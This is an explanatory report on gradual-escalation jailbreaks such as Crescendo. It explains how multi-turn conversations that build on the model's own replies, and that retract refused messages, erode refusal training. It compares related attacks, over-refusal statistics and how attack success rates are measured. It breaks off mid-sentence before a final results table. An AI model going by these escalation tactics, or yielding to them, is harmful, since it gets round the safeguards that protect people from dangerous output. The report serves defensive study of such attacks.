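# Gradual-escalation jailbreaks: how harmless steps in a conversation add up to a harmful answer

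## How chat models read a conversation and learn to refuse

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse some requests, including requests for help with weapons or fraud. A gradual-escalation attack gets around that training over several messages. Each message looks acceptable alone and builds on what the model has already written, and the conversation ends with an answer that the model would have refused to give if asked directly. This can work because of what a model reads before it answers and how it learned to refuse.

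### What the model reads

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights during training, and a conversation does not change them, so the same model answers the first message and the thirtieth, but with different input. A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply, including its own earlier replies. The model predicts a continuation of this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adding each new token to the text before predicting the next.

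Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the company's interface as stateless, so a program has to send the full conversation history with every new message. OpenAI likewise treats each request as independent and tells programmers to append the model's last output to the next input. Both companies can also store the history, but this only saves the programmer from resending it. When OpenAI chains stored replies together, it still bills all the earlier input as input.

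A model receives its earlier replies as labeled text. According to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, the model treats messages labeled "assistant" as its own earlier output. The label can be wrong, since Anthropic notes that programmers can fill in earlier replies that Claude never wrote. The model has no separate memory of the conversation to check the transcript against. Some reasoning models can also read their own reasoning from earlier turns, but that too arrives as part of the context.

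Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on longer conversations, put the same thing formally. They treat a conversation as a trajectory, an ordered whole. If $u_t$ stands for the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the model's reply to it, a conversation of $T$ turns is the sequence

$$(u_1, a_1),\ (u_2, a_2),\ \dots,\ (u_T, a_T).$$

Apart from extras such as retrieved documents, the model's input is the whole conversation $h_t$, up to and including the user's latest message. The model draws its reply $a_t$ from a probability distribution $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. That reply influences the user's next message and becomes part of the input to every later reply.

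The context window is the maximum number of tokens in one request, counting input, output and any reasoning, so it limits how much history fits. Li and colleagues point out that once a conversation outgrows the window, the system has to cut the history, summarise it or look up pieces of it as needed. The context of a very long conversation can therefore be shorter than the conversation itself.

A model's behaviour can change with its context even when its weights stay the same. If a model is given a few English words paired with their French translations, then an English word alone, it will usually supply the French. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar example, with "cheese" as the last word and "fromage" as the hoped-for reply, to explain in-context learning, the tendency of a model to pick up a pattern from its context without any training. The effect can be large. In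 one experiment in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a model solved 40.8% of a set of problems when it saw each problem alone, and the same model with the same weights solved 67.4% when sixteen worked solutions came first.

How this happens inside the network is still largely unknown. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial account. It shows that a transformer block, the basic unit of these networks, gives the same output for a request with its context as it would for the request alone with slightly different weights. The stored weights don't change, so a new conversation starts from the original behaviour. But within a conversation, context can change the model's behaviour in some of the ways one would otherwise expect to require training, and there is no obvious reason why refusals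 should be exempt.

### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Refusal training later teaches it to decline harmful requests. For a harmless example, suppose the developers of a library's chat model want it never to reveal how a detective novel ends.

Developers collect requests, such as "Who is the murderer in this book?" For each request, they obtain a preferred reply, in which the model politely declines, and a rejected reply, in which it names the murderer. Then they adjust the model's weights over thousands of these pairs to make the preferred replies more probable and the rejected ones less probable. They also need pairs that discourage needless refusals. For "Who wrote this book?", the preferred reply names the author and the rejected reply is a refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model*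 (2026) describes preference data with both kinds of pair.

A widely used version of the update comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a request $x$ with preferred reply $y^+$ and rejected reply $y^-$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

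Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to reply $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability given by a copy of the model frozen before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If training then makes the polite refusal ten times as probable as it was and the spoiler a tenth as probable, the loss falls to about 0.49 with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting. The update raises the probability of one reply relative to another, given $x$. It contains no rule about murderers or endings, so the model has to extrapolate any general policy from the pairs.

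Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method with the same goal, first fits a separate reward model to people's choices between replies. It then trains the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far the chat model moves from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues designed their method to achieve the same objective without a separate reward model.

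Developers differ in where they get the replies they train on. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals that its small language model produced when instructed to refuse, and adopted the model's own. A baseline in *QA-LIGN* (2025) took the preferred reply from a safety-trained Llama model and the rejected one from an uncensored variant of it. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, both replies had to come from the model in training, so most harmful requests yielded no pair because the model never complied with them and gave no reply to reject. Such data can correct only the failures that the chosen requests already provoke.

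### Mostly one request at a time

In the formula above, $x$ can be a single message or a whole conversation of forty turns. A model is trained to refuse at turn forty only if its developers include conversations that long, and in much of the published safety data $x$ is a single request.

The Allen Institute for AI published the whole training recipe for *Olmo 3* (2025). For the chat version of the model, 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) came from safety datasets, as did 26,671 of the 259,922 prompts for preference training. One of the three safety sources is WildGuardMix. *WildGuard* (2024) reports that its training part consists of 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 pairs of a prompt and a response. Olmo's preference data also includes 10,000 multi-turn conversations, but they are in a separate category from the safety data. The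 developers extended them from a general preference dataset to make the model more usable in conversation, and the preferred and rejected versions differ only in the last turn.

Other collections look similar. *Defensive M2S* (2026) reports 333,000 question-and-answer pairs in BeaverTails, a large safety dataset, and 4,053 dialogues in SafeDialBench, which tests safety over whole dialogues. Even work on multi-turn safety sometimes trains on single requests. *TRACE* (2026) trains on 400 single requests, each with a safe and a rejected reply, then evaluates its method on multi-turn conversations. The safe replies include 222 distinct refusals with a median length of 14 words.

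Nobody seems to have measured how common the pattern is. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets in *SafetyPrompts* and found that 112 were intended only for evaluation, while six consisted of good example interactions for training. They did not record the number of turns. Three of those six (EmpatheticDialogues, ProsocialDialog and SaFeRDialogues) are dialogue collections from 2019 to 2022, so researchers in the field were already working with conversations. The largest developers keep most of their safety data private, so the evidence supports little more than the claim that the pattern holds for much of the published data.

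### The cost of refusing too much

Developers who try to close a gap in refusals by making the model more cautious risk over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests. A standard test for over-refusal, XSTest, uses safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse many harmless ones too. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to refuse requests for political persuasion. Its average rate of unsafe replies on three broader tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that over-refusal rose from 1.6% to 41.2% under one safety-training method and to 36.4%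 under another, again in a small model. Large commercial models may well balance safety and over-refusal better, and better training data helps. When López-Ávila and colleagues added matched pairs of requests from either side of the boundary between harmful and harmless, over-refusal on new pairs fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

The trade-off matters for gradual escalation because the attack begins with harmless questions, which a model with a low rate of over-refusal will rightly answer.

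### Jailbreaks and how researchers test for them

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. For the library's model, any message or series of messages that gets it to reveal the murderer's name would count.

To test for jailbreaks, researchers draw up a list of harmful goals. An attacker, which may be a person or another language model, pursues each goal in conversation with the target model, and a judge, again a person or a model, reads the outcome and decides whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of goals for which the judge counts a success:

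$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{goals the judge counts as reached}}{\text{all goals tested}}.$$

If a tester tries to extract the endings of 20 novels and the judge finds the murderer's name in 7 of the final replies, the attack success rate (ASR) is 35%. Testers who allow several attempts per goal report ASR@N, the share of goals reached in at least one of N attempts, which cannot fall as N grows.

*Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes a typical automated set-up for the gradual-escalation attack of the same name. GPT-4 played the attacker and wrote each message based on the target's last reply. A judge model decided whether the output fulfilled the task, and a second judge reviewed the first one's reasoning so that fewer real successes would be missed. With GPT-4 also as the target, the attack reached 49 of 50 goals (98%). GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about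 current models.

An attack's measured success rate depends on how accurately the judge labels replies. Model judges are popular because they are cheap and often agree with people. Li and colleagues cite agreement of over 80%, but that figure comes from a benchmark of general answers in areas such as writing, maths and coding. Judging whether a reply gives real help towards a harmful act is a different task. Results can also be circular if a chat model has merely learned to satisfy its judge. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a family of safety classifiers, describes testing a chat model after safety training with two other models as judges instead of Qwen3Guard, to avoid this risk.

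### Refusals and monitors

A chat product can withhold a harmful answer in two ways. The target model can refuse, or a separate system called a monitor can check messages, replies or whole conversations and block them. The model predicts a refusal from the context using the same weights that produce all its other replies, so whatever shifts its behaviour in a conversation can shift its refusals too. In the library example, a monitor would be a second program that scans each outgoing reply for the murderer's name.

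WildGuard, whose training data appeared above, is a moderation model that can serve as a monitor. It classifies whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. A monitor has its own weights and input, so a conversation that gradually gets the target model to comply may not affect the monitor. But a monitor that reads one message at a time is unlikely to flag a message that is harmless on its own.

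The distinction between a model's refusal and a filter's block also changes what a test measures. In some of their manual tests, Russinovich and Salem saw the target model write the forbidden content before an output filter blocked it. They confirmed this by running the attack on Gemini Pro without the filter. They counted the attack as a success because the model had not refused, although a user of the filtered product would not have received the text.

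## What counts as a gradual-escalation attack

A gradual-escalation attack is a jailbreak spread over several turns that meets three conditions. Each of the user's messages is acceptable on its own. Later messages build on what the model has already written. The model would have refused to produce the final output if asked for it directly.

The library's chat model, for example, must not reveal how a detective novel ends. A user asks how detective novelists usually mislead their readers, then which of those tricks this novel uses, then which character benefits from the trick the model has just described. The user never asks who the murderer is, but the model's last reply reveals it, because the user has turned the forbidden question into a question about the model's previous answer.

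A message is "acceptable when read alone" if a reader who sees nothing else would find no reason to refuse it. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because many messages in a real conversation mean very little by themselves. Nobody could object to "tell me more about the second one" without knowing what the second one is. The messages in successful attacks do seem to meet this condition. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) ran a detector built to recognise unsafe prompts on the user's messages from 149 successful attacks and 2,000 ordinary conversations, and scored each conversation by its most suspicious message. Given one attack and one ordinary conversation at random, the detector scored the attack higher about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The detector is weak, and it did little better than chance on a second target model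 even with other attacks, so a better detector might still find something in single messages.

### When an attack has succeeded

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give a formal account of multi-turn jailbreaks. (The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security, and this is a different group from the Li and colleagues of *Beyond Single-Turn*.) In their account an attacker has a harmful goal $g$ and a budget of $N$ turns. At turn $t$ the attacker writes a message $u_t$ in the light of the goal and of the history so far, $H_{t-1}$. The target model then draws its reply $a_t$, and the history grows by one message and one reply. For a single conversation, in the notation of the previous section,

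$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, u_t), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(u_t, a_t)\}.$$

The history begins either empty or with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. After each turn the judge $J$ scores how well the output fulfils the goal. In the simplest case the output is just the latest reply, so $s_t = J(a_t, g)$. The attack succeeds if

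$$\exists\, t \le N \ \text{ such that } \ s_t \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the tester sets in advance. Sheta and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 and a budget of ten turns. Suppose the judge scores four successive replies 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95. With their settings the attack succeeds at turn four. With a budget of three turns it fails, and with a threshold of 0.7 it succeeds a turn earlier.

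This criterion isn't specific to gradual escalation, since an attacker who sends the same blunt request ten times and gets an answer on the tenth would satisfy it too. It also doesn't test whether the target would have refused a direct request. This matters because in one of Li and colleagues' own experiments, direct requests alone reached 43% of the goals on the model DeepSeek-V3. A tester therefore needs the formula to count successes and the three conditions to tell which of them qualify as gradual escalation.

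### Crescendo

The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo. Three Microsoft researchers, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, named it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The paper compares Crescendo with two earlier multi-turn jailbreaks, from which it differs by relying more heavily on the target model's own output. The conversation opens with a general question related to the goal. Each later message builds on something in the last reply and asks for a little more, so the model supplies most of the specifics and the user rarely has to name the goal. *PsychoPass* (2026), which analyses such conversations, describes the model's previous response as a foothold for the next step. Russinovich and colleagues compare the method to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a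 small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

If the target refuses, the attacker removes the refused message from the conversation and tries a different one. People can do this by hand in chat products that let them edit messages, and the researchers' automated version does it up to ten times per conversation. The target's conversation history then contains no refusals. The formula above is too simple partly because it shows the history growing steadily.

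The researchers first tried Crescendo by hand on ten tasks and seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and LLaMA-3. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, with up to four attempts per task. They then tested an automated version on 50 harmful goals, with ten independent runs for each. The 98% success rate on GPT-4 in the previous section is the share of goals reached in at least one of the ten runs. The average success rate for a single run was 56.2%. For Gemini Pro, the two figures were 100% and 82.6%. These models are now several generations old. *CoFiBreak* (2026) reports that Crescendo on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 10.7% of the goals in a standard test set in one attempt and 40.9% in ten.

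Russinovich and colleagues thought the attack worked because the model's tendency to follow patterns and attend to recent text, particularly text it had written itself, eventually outweighed its refusal training. They tested this on a working three-message attack that aimed to get LLaMA-2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated the chance of compliance from the first word of the reply, since this model tended to begin with "Sure" when it complied and with "I" (as in "I cannot") when it refused. The estimated chance that the model would comply with the last message was 99.9% with all three messages in place and 17.3% without the first. The last message used a pronoun to refer to the swear word, and when the researchers replaced the pronoun with an explicit mention of the word, the chance of compliance fell below 1%.

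The researchers also gave the model its own preceding reply one sentence at a time. The model's chance of complying rose as the related text accumulated, and still reached about 100% after they removed the most influential sentence.

The explanation fits these results, but they come from one short conversation with one model and a very mild goal. The earlier conversation was also unchanged when the explicit mention caused the collapse, so LLaMA-2 may have been reacting to a word it had learned to avoid. Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the replies matter. The researchers replayed successful messages from one model on another without changing them. Some tasks still succeeded at least 90% of the time, but the success rate on two of the hardest was close to zero. Many of the replayed messages referred to things that the new target had never written.

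Some of the paper's successes do not meet the definition. The researchers recorded the fewest turns that the automated version needed for each of 15 tasks on five models. In 13 of the 75 combinations, it needed only one. These attacks had no earlier reply to build on, so they were either ordinary jailbreaks or requests that the model would have granted anyway. The 149 Crescendo attacks that Sheta and colleagues collected averaged 3.13 user messages, and the shortest also had only one.

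### Attacks that look similar

An attacker can send many messages without escalating. In PAIR, an automated method that Russinovich and colleagues used for comparison, an attacker model repeatedly rewrites a single prompt until the target complies. The attacker model uses each refusal to revise the prompt, but each version is still a disguised request for the whole forbidden output, and the target's earlier replies contribute nothing to the final answer.

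Many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, puts everything into one very long message. The attacker writes out a hundred or more harmful questions, each with a compliant answer, and adds the real question at the end. The method relies on in-context learning to make the model continue the pattern of compliant answers. A monitor that reads one message at a time has a fair chance of catching it, because the message is full of openly harmful text. Crescendo did better in the Microsoft comparison (56.2% against 37.0% for the average run on GPT-4). But the researchers had to rebuild the many-shot attack without its original code and with fewer examples than its inventors had recommended, so the real gap may be smaller.

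A fabricated dialogue, in which the attacker invents an earlier conversation where the model has already cooperated, comes closer to gradual escalation. As the previous section explained, a model has no separate memory to check its transcript against, so a convincing forgery may affect it in much the same way as a real history. Li and colleagues still exclude single prompts with invented dialogues from their survey. The distinction is useful in practice because in a real conversation the model can refuse at every turn, and the user needs only an ordinary chat window. The Contextual Interaction Attack falls between the two. The target's replies are real, but an attacker model writes all the questions in advance, so they can't respond to those replies.

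A user can also break a harmful task into sub-questions that have little to do with one another and combine the answers afterward. If the user could ask them in any order and learn just as much, the later questions do not build on the earlier replies, and the attack is decomposition rather than gradual escalation. If the user asks each question in a separate conversation, no single conversation contains enough to reveal the goal.

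These boundaries are less clear in practice. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) compares Crescendo with two other automated attacks. ActorAttack introduces fictional characters connected to the goal and holds back the harmful part until late in the conversation. X-Teaming writes a complete plan before sending the first message, then follows it turn by turn. Either attack can produce a conversation that meets all three conditions, although the harm in an ActorAttack conversation may appear rather suddenly for a gradual attack.

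### The taxonomy of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found 45 methods for multi-turn jailbreaks. They sorted the methods by how the attacker organises the harmful goal and by observation scope, which is how much a monitor would have to see to detect the attack. The scope can be one turn, one conversation or several linked conversations.

| Category | What the attacker organises | Observation scope usually needed |
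|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | The content of the messages, so that earlier turns make a later request seem reasonable | One conversation |
| Strategy refinement | The plan behind the messages, which the attacker may fix in advance or revise after each reply | One conversation |
| Trajectory branching | Several related conversations with the same goal, where results from one guide the others | Several linked conversations |
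| Session splitting | Parts of the goal, spread over separate conversations and combined afterwards | Several linked conversations |

A method can belong to more than one category. Crescendo counts as dialogue escalation because of how its messages build up, and as strategy refinement because the attacker adjusts its approach after each reply. ActorAttack and X-Teaming have the same two labels. Two reviewers agreed on the labels for 40 of the 45 methods before discussing the other five, which is good agreement for categories that overlap this much.

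Dialogue escalation is the nearest category to gradual escalation, but it is wider, since Li and colleagues also include decomposition into loosely connected sub-questions. The observation scopes are probably the more useful half of the scheme, because they classify attacks by what a defender can see rather than by the attacker's methods. Assigning them still takes judgement. Li and colleagues list Crescendo with a scope of one conversation under dialogue escalation and one turn under strategy refinement. The wider scope makes more sense for an attack whose messages are acceptable alone, although a monitor that also read the model's replies might catch the last turn without any history.

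### Honest users and changing aims

None of the three conditions concerns the user's intent. A student writing an essay on how detective novels deceive their readers could send the library's model exactly the messages from the example above. The student might simply be curious, with each answer prompting the next question until the model names the murderer. Under the definition, this would look like an attack even though the student wasn't attacking the model.

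Harmless conversations that escalate are common enough that researchers now write them to train defences. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), a different system from the method of that name in the previous section, started from 600 harmless questions on sensitive subjects and added up to three earlier turns that escalate towards each one. The resulting conversations escalate as an attack does but end in a question that the model should answer. The defence trained on them scores a benign and an adversarial reading of every conversation before it decides how to respond. Persistence doesn't prove bad intent either. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether models become more helpful once users explain themselves. Its simulated users push back after an unhelpful reply and then give their real, harmless reasons.

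That last case exposes a weakness in the definition. Suppose a model refuses a question, the user explains a legitimate purpose over a few turns, and the model then answers. Every message was acceptable, the later ones responded to the model's replies, and the model had refused the direct request. But the model was right to answer, because the conversation gave it information it lacked at first. So the condition about direct refusal should also require that the output be one the model ought to withhold given the whole conversation. The definition then excludes the case of an honest student who receives a harmless answer, but still includes that of an honest student who receives instructions for a weapon, at least as far as the model's failure is concerned.

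A user may plan a harmful question from the start or think of it partway through, but if the messages are the same, the model has the same text to respond to. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of short dialogues about images in which the first two user messages are identical and only the third differs. In one pair, about people standing near the edge of a cliff, the safe version ends with a question about safety equipment for hikers, while the unsafe version ends with a question about which part of the rock might give way. A good model should answer both users in the same way until the third message, because nothing before it distinguishes them. Even the third message is not conclusive, since a park ranger might also ask about unstable rock, and the dialogue is unsafe only because its writers gave the user a harmful aim.

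Liu and colleagues also reverse the design, starting with a message that states a harmful purpose and following it with ordinary questions. This is not gradual escalation, because the first message is unacceptable on its own, but the stated purpose should still affect how the model treats everything after it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes the same point about a user who asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill a relative. Claude should decline, and it may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if the user says it was a joke.

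Intent matters when a user states it. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses sets of prompts that keep the task the same and change only whether the stated purpose is benign, ambiguous or malicious. A gradual-escalation attacker, however, has no reason to state a malicious purpose. In the formal account, the goal $g$ guides the attacker's messages and the judge's scores but never appears in what the target reads. Researchers know the goal because they assigned it, but a deployed model has to infer a goal or respond without knowing it.

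Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending the same message and choose the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to grant even if most senders mean ill, because the possible harm is small. Anthropic notes that this approach can also help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. It extends naturally to gradual escalation if Claude imagines a thousand people who have had the same conversation so far. Their motives still vary, but the conversation narrows down who they are likely to be, and the content of the next reply determines how much harm the worst of them could do with it.

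On this view, content and path are enough to show that a model made a mistake, and intent matters mainly for deciding whether to blame the user. Danger can also build up in a conversation without an attacker. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training for cases where an ordinary-looking request takes on a different meaning after earlier signs of distress, including the risk of suicide. The model has to connect the turns in these cases too, but the user needs help, and treating them as an adversary could make things worse.

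## How often the attacks succeed and how success is counted

Two research groups ran Crescendo against GPT-4o with the same 159 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public collection. *SEMA-AUTO* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported success on 43.4% of the goals, while *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported rates from 64.8% to 79.3%. Neither group made an obvious mistake. Besides the choice of goals, a success rate depends on how many turns and attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacker may retract messages that the model refused, and which judge reads the replies. The two groups did not use the same settings for all of these.

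### Attempts, turns and retracted messages

Luck plays a part in any attack, because a chat model draws its replies from a probability distribution. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of reaching a goal each time someone tries it, and the tries are independent. It fails five times in a row with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so it succeeds at least once in five tries 41% of the time. ASR@N counts success in this way. If $G$ is the set of goals, and $s_g^{(n)}$ is 1 when the judge accepts attempt $n$ at goal $g$ and 0 otherwise, then

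$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{1 \le n \le N} s_g^{(n)}.$$

A tester could honestly describe this attack as 10% successful (ASR@1) or 41% successful (ASR@5).

ASR@1 alone is not enough to calculate ASR@5, however, because some goals are harder than others. Suppose the library's model must not reveal the endings of 20 novels. If an attack has a 10% chance with each novel, five attempts at each should extract about eight endings. If it always works on two of the novels and never on the other 18, the average for one attempt is still 10%, but five attempts extract only the same two endings. Real attacks fall somewhere between these extremes. For example, Crescendo's success rate on Claude Opus 4.6, given in the previous section, was 10.7% with one attempt and 40.9% with ten. If the goals had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the rate with ten attempts would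 have been about 68%.

A conversation also gives the attacker several chances within one attempt. The formal account in the previous section counts an attack as successful if the judge accepts any reply within the turn budget. Feng and colleagues argue for scoring only the last reply, which makes each conversation count as one attempt, whatever its length. If the judge scores every reply, a ten-turn attack has ten chances to pass and a single-turn attack has only one, so comparing them is unfair. Scoring more replies also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly accepts 2% of harmless replies will accept at least one out of ten about 18% of the time, if its errors are independent.

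The choice between counting only the last reply and counting any reply matters most for attacks that continue after they have succeeded. GOAT, an automated attack, has no judge of its own and always runs for ten turns. Against the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 5.0% of the HarmBench goals when only the model's last reply counted, but on 66.7% when any reply could count. Crescendo stops once its internal judge rates a reply as a success, so its rate rose only from 48.4% to 56.6%.

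Final-turn scoring compares attacks more fairly, but it can badly understate the danger. A user who receives harmful instructions at turn four still has them even if the model refuses at turn ten. Both methods can also miss harm that builds up over several replies, none of which would be enough alone. Zhang and colleagues' definition of success allows for this, since the judge may read either one reply or the whole conversation.

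Retraction is harder to see in a reported rate. Each time Crescendo or a similar attack replaces a refused message, it gets an extra try that the tester doesn't count as a separate attempt. Retraction also makes attacks look shorter than they are. The Chain of Attack method averages 2.7 turns in Feng and colleagues' tests, but that figure includes only the turns left in the final conversation, and the attack used many more. Rates that depend on retraction may overstate how often an attack would succeed against a product that keeps every turn.

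### Judges and goals

Feng and colleagues also scored Crescendo's attacks on GPT-4o with three judges, using 520 goals from another collection, AdvBench. The success rate was 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini judged the replies under detailed instructions, 44.2% with HarmBench's classifier, and 88.8% with Qwen3Guard. The rates most likely differ so widely because the judges apply different criteria. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini exclude harmful replies that do not fulfil the request. Qwen3Guard, a moderation model, labels a reply safe, controversial or unsafe, and the researchers counted every unsafe reply as a success. A harmful reply on a related subject could therefore count as a success with Qwen3Guard but not with GPT-4o-mini.

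An attack with an internal judge stops at the first reply the judge accepts, even if the judge accepts it by mistake. If testers use the same judge for the final score, it is likely to repeat such mistakes in the attack's favour. One rival attack in Feng and colleagues' comparison used the HarmBench classifier internally. When the same classifier gave the final score, this attack had a success rate of 90.2% against Llama-3.1-8B on the AdvBench goals, compared with 88.1% for SEMA, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers. When GPT-4o-mini gave the score, the rival attack's rate was 62.9% and SEMA's was 79.0%.

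The choice between AdvBench and HarmBench, both general collections of goals, seems to matter less. Feng and colleagues tested Crescendo on five models, with the HarmBench classifier as judge throughout, and for each model the success rates on the two collections were within about eight percentage points of each other. Rates differ far more between narrower subjects. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report by the technology company Cisco, gives average rates across 15 models for each category of harm, ranging from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder. Each of these two figures comes from fewer than 80 attacks, and Cisco deliberately included difficult prompts, so the exact values mean little. But a test set with many goals from one category could easily produce a very different average from a set with few.

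### Results with the same budget and the same judges

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to test how much of the difference between published attacks remains under the same conditions. They ran five automated attacks on the 159 HarmBench goals: Crescendo, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker (called ActorAttack in the previous section).

Each attack first ran with the settings from its original paper, its own judge and up to 50 exchanges with the target. The researchers then cut the budget to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they went back to the results from the larger budget and counted a success only if three judges agreed on it. Finally they combined the small budget with the three judges. These are the results for GPT-5, in percent:

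| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Crescendo rose from last place to second, and Foot-in-the-Door fell from second place to last. On the other three models in the study, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, Crescendo came first under the strictest conditions, with success rates of 67.3%, 63.5% and 45.9%. Much of the large advantage that newer attacks appeared to have over Crescendo in the original papers came from more searching or more generous judges.

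The table also separates the two causes. ActorBreaker lost more from the smaller budget, which fits its design because it can switch to a different approach when one fails. Foot-in-the-Door lost only 5.7 points when the budget shrank but 59.1 points when three judges had to agree. It needed few exchanges to succeed by its own judge's standard, but the other judges rarely counted the result as a success.

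The three-judge rule may understate how often attacks that use a lenient internal judge can succeed. Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to replies that the attacks had already produced. An attack with a lenient judge stops early, perhaps with a partial answer, before it can obtain a fuller one that stricter judges would accept. Foot-in-the-Door might do better than 12.0% if a stricter judge decided when it should stop. The sample is also fairly small. Crescendo's rate on GPT-4o rose from 74.2% to 79.3% when its budget shrank, but the difference is probably chance, since a smaller budget is unlikely to help. Gaps of a few points elsewhere in the results may also be chance.

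Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that succeeded most often under the strictest conditions, are the only two of the five that write each message after reading the model's latest reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may explain the two attacks' higher success rates. That would fit the idea that an escalating attack gets much of its strength from the model's own answers, but five attacks are too few to establish this.

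*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) controls the budget by sending every model the same user messages, so no model faces a more persistent attacker than another. The benchmark contains 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful goals. Two judges, LLaMA Guard and GPT-4o-mini, score the replies. Song and colleagues report success rates up to 54.0% higher than the next-best of four older multi-turn collections on a small DeepSeek model, and up to 34.6% higher on GPT-4.1-mini. They also found some categories of harm in which models appear safe in single-turn tests but are much more vulnerable over several turns.

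The high rates partly reflect how Song and colleagues chose the scripts. They had language models write candidates, tried these on a group of target models, and kept the ones that often succeeded according to LLaMA Guard and GPT-4o-mini, the same judges that later scored the benchmark. If both judges tend to make the same errors, this selection will have favoured scripts that exploit them. The benchmark is still useful for comparing models, but its margin over older collections is probably overstated. Unlike MT-JailBench, Song and colleagues report the share of scripts that succeed. Each goal has about four scripts on average, and goals with more scripts count for more.

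Scripts are also a limited measure of gradual escalation because they cannot respond to what the model writes. Before adding new scripts, Song and colleagues tested a filtered set assembled from existing collections. It succeeded 10.77% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, as scored by LLaMA Guard. Crescendo, which adapts to each reply, reached 48.4% on the same model in Feng and colleagues' tests. The comparison is loose because the goals and judges differed, but a low score on scripted attacks is weak evidence that a model would resist a person who adapts to its answers.

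### From human attackers to the models of 2026

In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, first showed how large the problem was by having people attack models protected by published defences in multi-turn conversations. The human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of the HarmBench goals, while automated single-turn attacks had reached only single-digit success rates against the same defences. Song and colleagues count 537 attacks of 2 to 34 turns in the resulting collection, known as MHJ. The study showed that defences that look strong in automated tests can fail against human attackers. It could not show how much of the difference came from the extra turns, because the attackers were also human instead of automated.

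Automated attacks now reach similar rates on some models. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, ran X-Teaming and ActorBreaker on the 159 HarmBench goals against six models. (Wei and Erichson also worked on MT-JailBench.) Each attack had five turns. If it failed, it continued the same conversation for up to five more. The success rates, in percent, were:

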